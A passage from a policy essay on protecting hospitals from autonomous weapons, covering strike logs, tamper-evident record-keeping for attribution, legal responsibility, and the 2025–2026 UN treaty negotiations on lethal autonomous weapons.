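Monitoring the zone for strikes probably gives the most assurance for the effort, because it checks the outcome that people there care about and requires nobody to reveal software. The agreement should forbid strikes in the zone whatever their cause, so that an army cannot excuse one by showing that its geofence was installed. Monitoring shows only what has already happened, so inspections and software fingerprints can add some assurance about future compliance.

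### What a strike log should record

After a weapon has hit a hospital, investigators need to find out which step failed. A well-designed log could answer many of their questions:

| Entry in the log | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|
| Who activated the weapon, when, and for what area, period and target profile | Who had to judge the attack's lawfulness, and what they could have foreseen |
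| Date and fingerprint of the no-strike list | Whether the weapon carried the hospital's entry |
| Position from each navigation source, with its estimated error | Whether jamming or spoofing had shifted the weapon's position |
| Camera frames and the detector's scores | Whether the emblem was visible, and whether the software missed it |
| Result of every check before the strike | Whether the software found a conflict and struck anyway |
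| Changes and overrides, with names and times | Whether a person had removed the limit |

A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it strikes. The launch unit should therefore keep a copy of everything known at launch, including the no-strike list, and the munition should transmit the data it records in flight before its final dive. If jamming blocks the transmission, only the launch record may survive. That record would show whether a hospital that was hit was on the list, but not what the camera recorded in the last few seconds.

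Most proposals leave the log with the army that fired the weapon. The experts' December 2025 draft would have required states to maintain effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may violate the law of war. A 2026 draft added requirements that a weapon's operation be traceable and explainable. The ICRC's August working paper (ICRC, 2026) linked these requirements to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Neither the internal mechanisms nor the added requirements would give victims access to the log.

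Just Security goes somewhat further, proposing that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose which algorithms, if any, played a part in an incident of civilian harm. The rule would cover software that only suggests targets. Such a disclosure could have settled the dispute over AI's role in the Minab school strike, at least for people who trusted the Pentagon's answer.

### Attribution and responsibility

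Logs can also help establish who launched a weapon, which is often unclear when several armies fly the same model. A wrongly accused army has good reason to open its log, but it must also show that it has deleted nothing. It can do this by including in each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so that removing an entry breaks the chain, and by depositing the latest fingerprint with a neutral body every day. A slightly more elaborate arrangement of fingerprints would let it reveal only the launches near the hospital in the hour before the strike.

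The army could still launch a weapon without logging it. Investigators might discover this from a fragment whose serial number is not in the log, which is a good reason for monitors to reach the site before anyone clears it.

Identifying the army does not settle who is responsible. The December draft restated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and stays with states, parties to the conflict and individuals. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation, even if no individual has committed a crime. Convicting a person of deliberately attacking a hospital generally requires proving intent and knowledge. The American military brought no criminal charges over Kunduz on the grounds that those involved lacked such knowledge. Knowledge will be even harder to prove with autonomous weapons, because the person who activates one seldom knows what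 it will strike.

A log would let investigators shift their attention from the strike to the decisions that preceded it. Somebody may have launched the weapon with an old list, narrowed the buffer or dismissed a warning, all of which can be grounds for discipline and sometimes prosecution. The log could also clear people, since a mistaken strike does not necessarily break the law if the army took every feasible precaution. Commanders who fear what the log contains will be tempted to switch it off, so a weapon should not arm unless its log is working.

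### The treaty talks after November 2026

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Group of Governmental Experts agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The December 2025 draft added a limit on the number of strikes a weapon may carry out on its own, timely deactivation or self-destruction, and operation within "a defined perimeter".

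These measures would protect a hospital less than they appear to. The draft said that countries "should" take them but did not require it. A perimeter confines the weapon to an area, but the hospital may be inside that area. The draft did not mention no-strike lists, emblems or humanitarian notifications.

The experts adopted a later version by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded many changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

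At least one provision, the paragraph on legal reviews, seems to have become stronger. The December draft said that countries "should" conduct these reviews, but Turkey's statement on 4 September lists the paragraph among those that use "must". Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, added that each state would conduct the reviews according to its own obligations. A state that has accepted no duty to review weapons could therefore argue that the paragraph changes nothing.

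The definition may also leave out weapons sent against targets that the attackers have already identified. Before it was adopted without a vote, the group's chair recorded an understanding about weapons sent against a "specific group of targets", such as a particular enemy formation. The chair contrasted these with weapons that pick their own targets from a general category, which the definition covers. A munition sent against one identified tank column might therefore fall outside the definition, and so outside any limits that depend on it. But the column may include a field ambulance, which the munition would need to recognise just as much as one searching a whole district would.

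In November, the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to decide what to do with the experts' text. The convention's 128 states parties decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block what most others support. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. JURIST reports that the conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and left the decision on whether it will be binding for after the drafting is finished.

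Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view has some support, since the group will now draft an instrument, but the disagreement that prevented a treaty mandate remains. At the September meeting, Russia, which considers existing law sufficient, wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Turkey opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Either country could block the result in 2028.

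Even if the December draft had become binding word for word, each state would have reviewed, tested and investigated its own weapons. The draft encouraged states to voluntarily share how they conduct legal reviews, but it gave neither an enemy nor a neutral body any right to check a state's weapons. To improve on this, the drafters could require every autonomous weapon to store and apply a list of protected places, and require its owner to deposit a fingerprint of the software and the list before using the weapon. Nobody would have to reveal source code.
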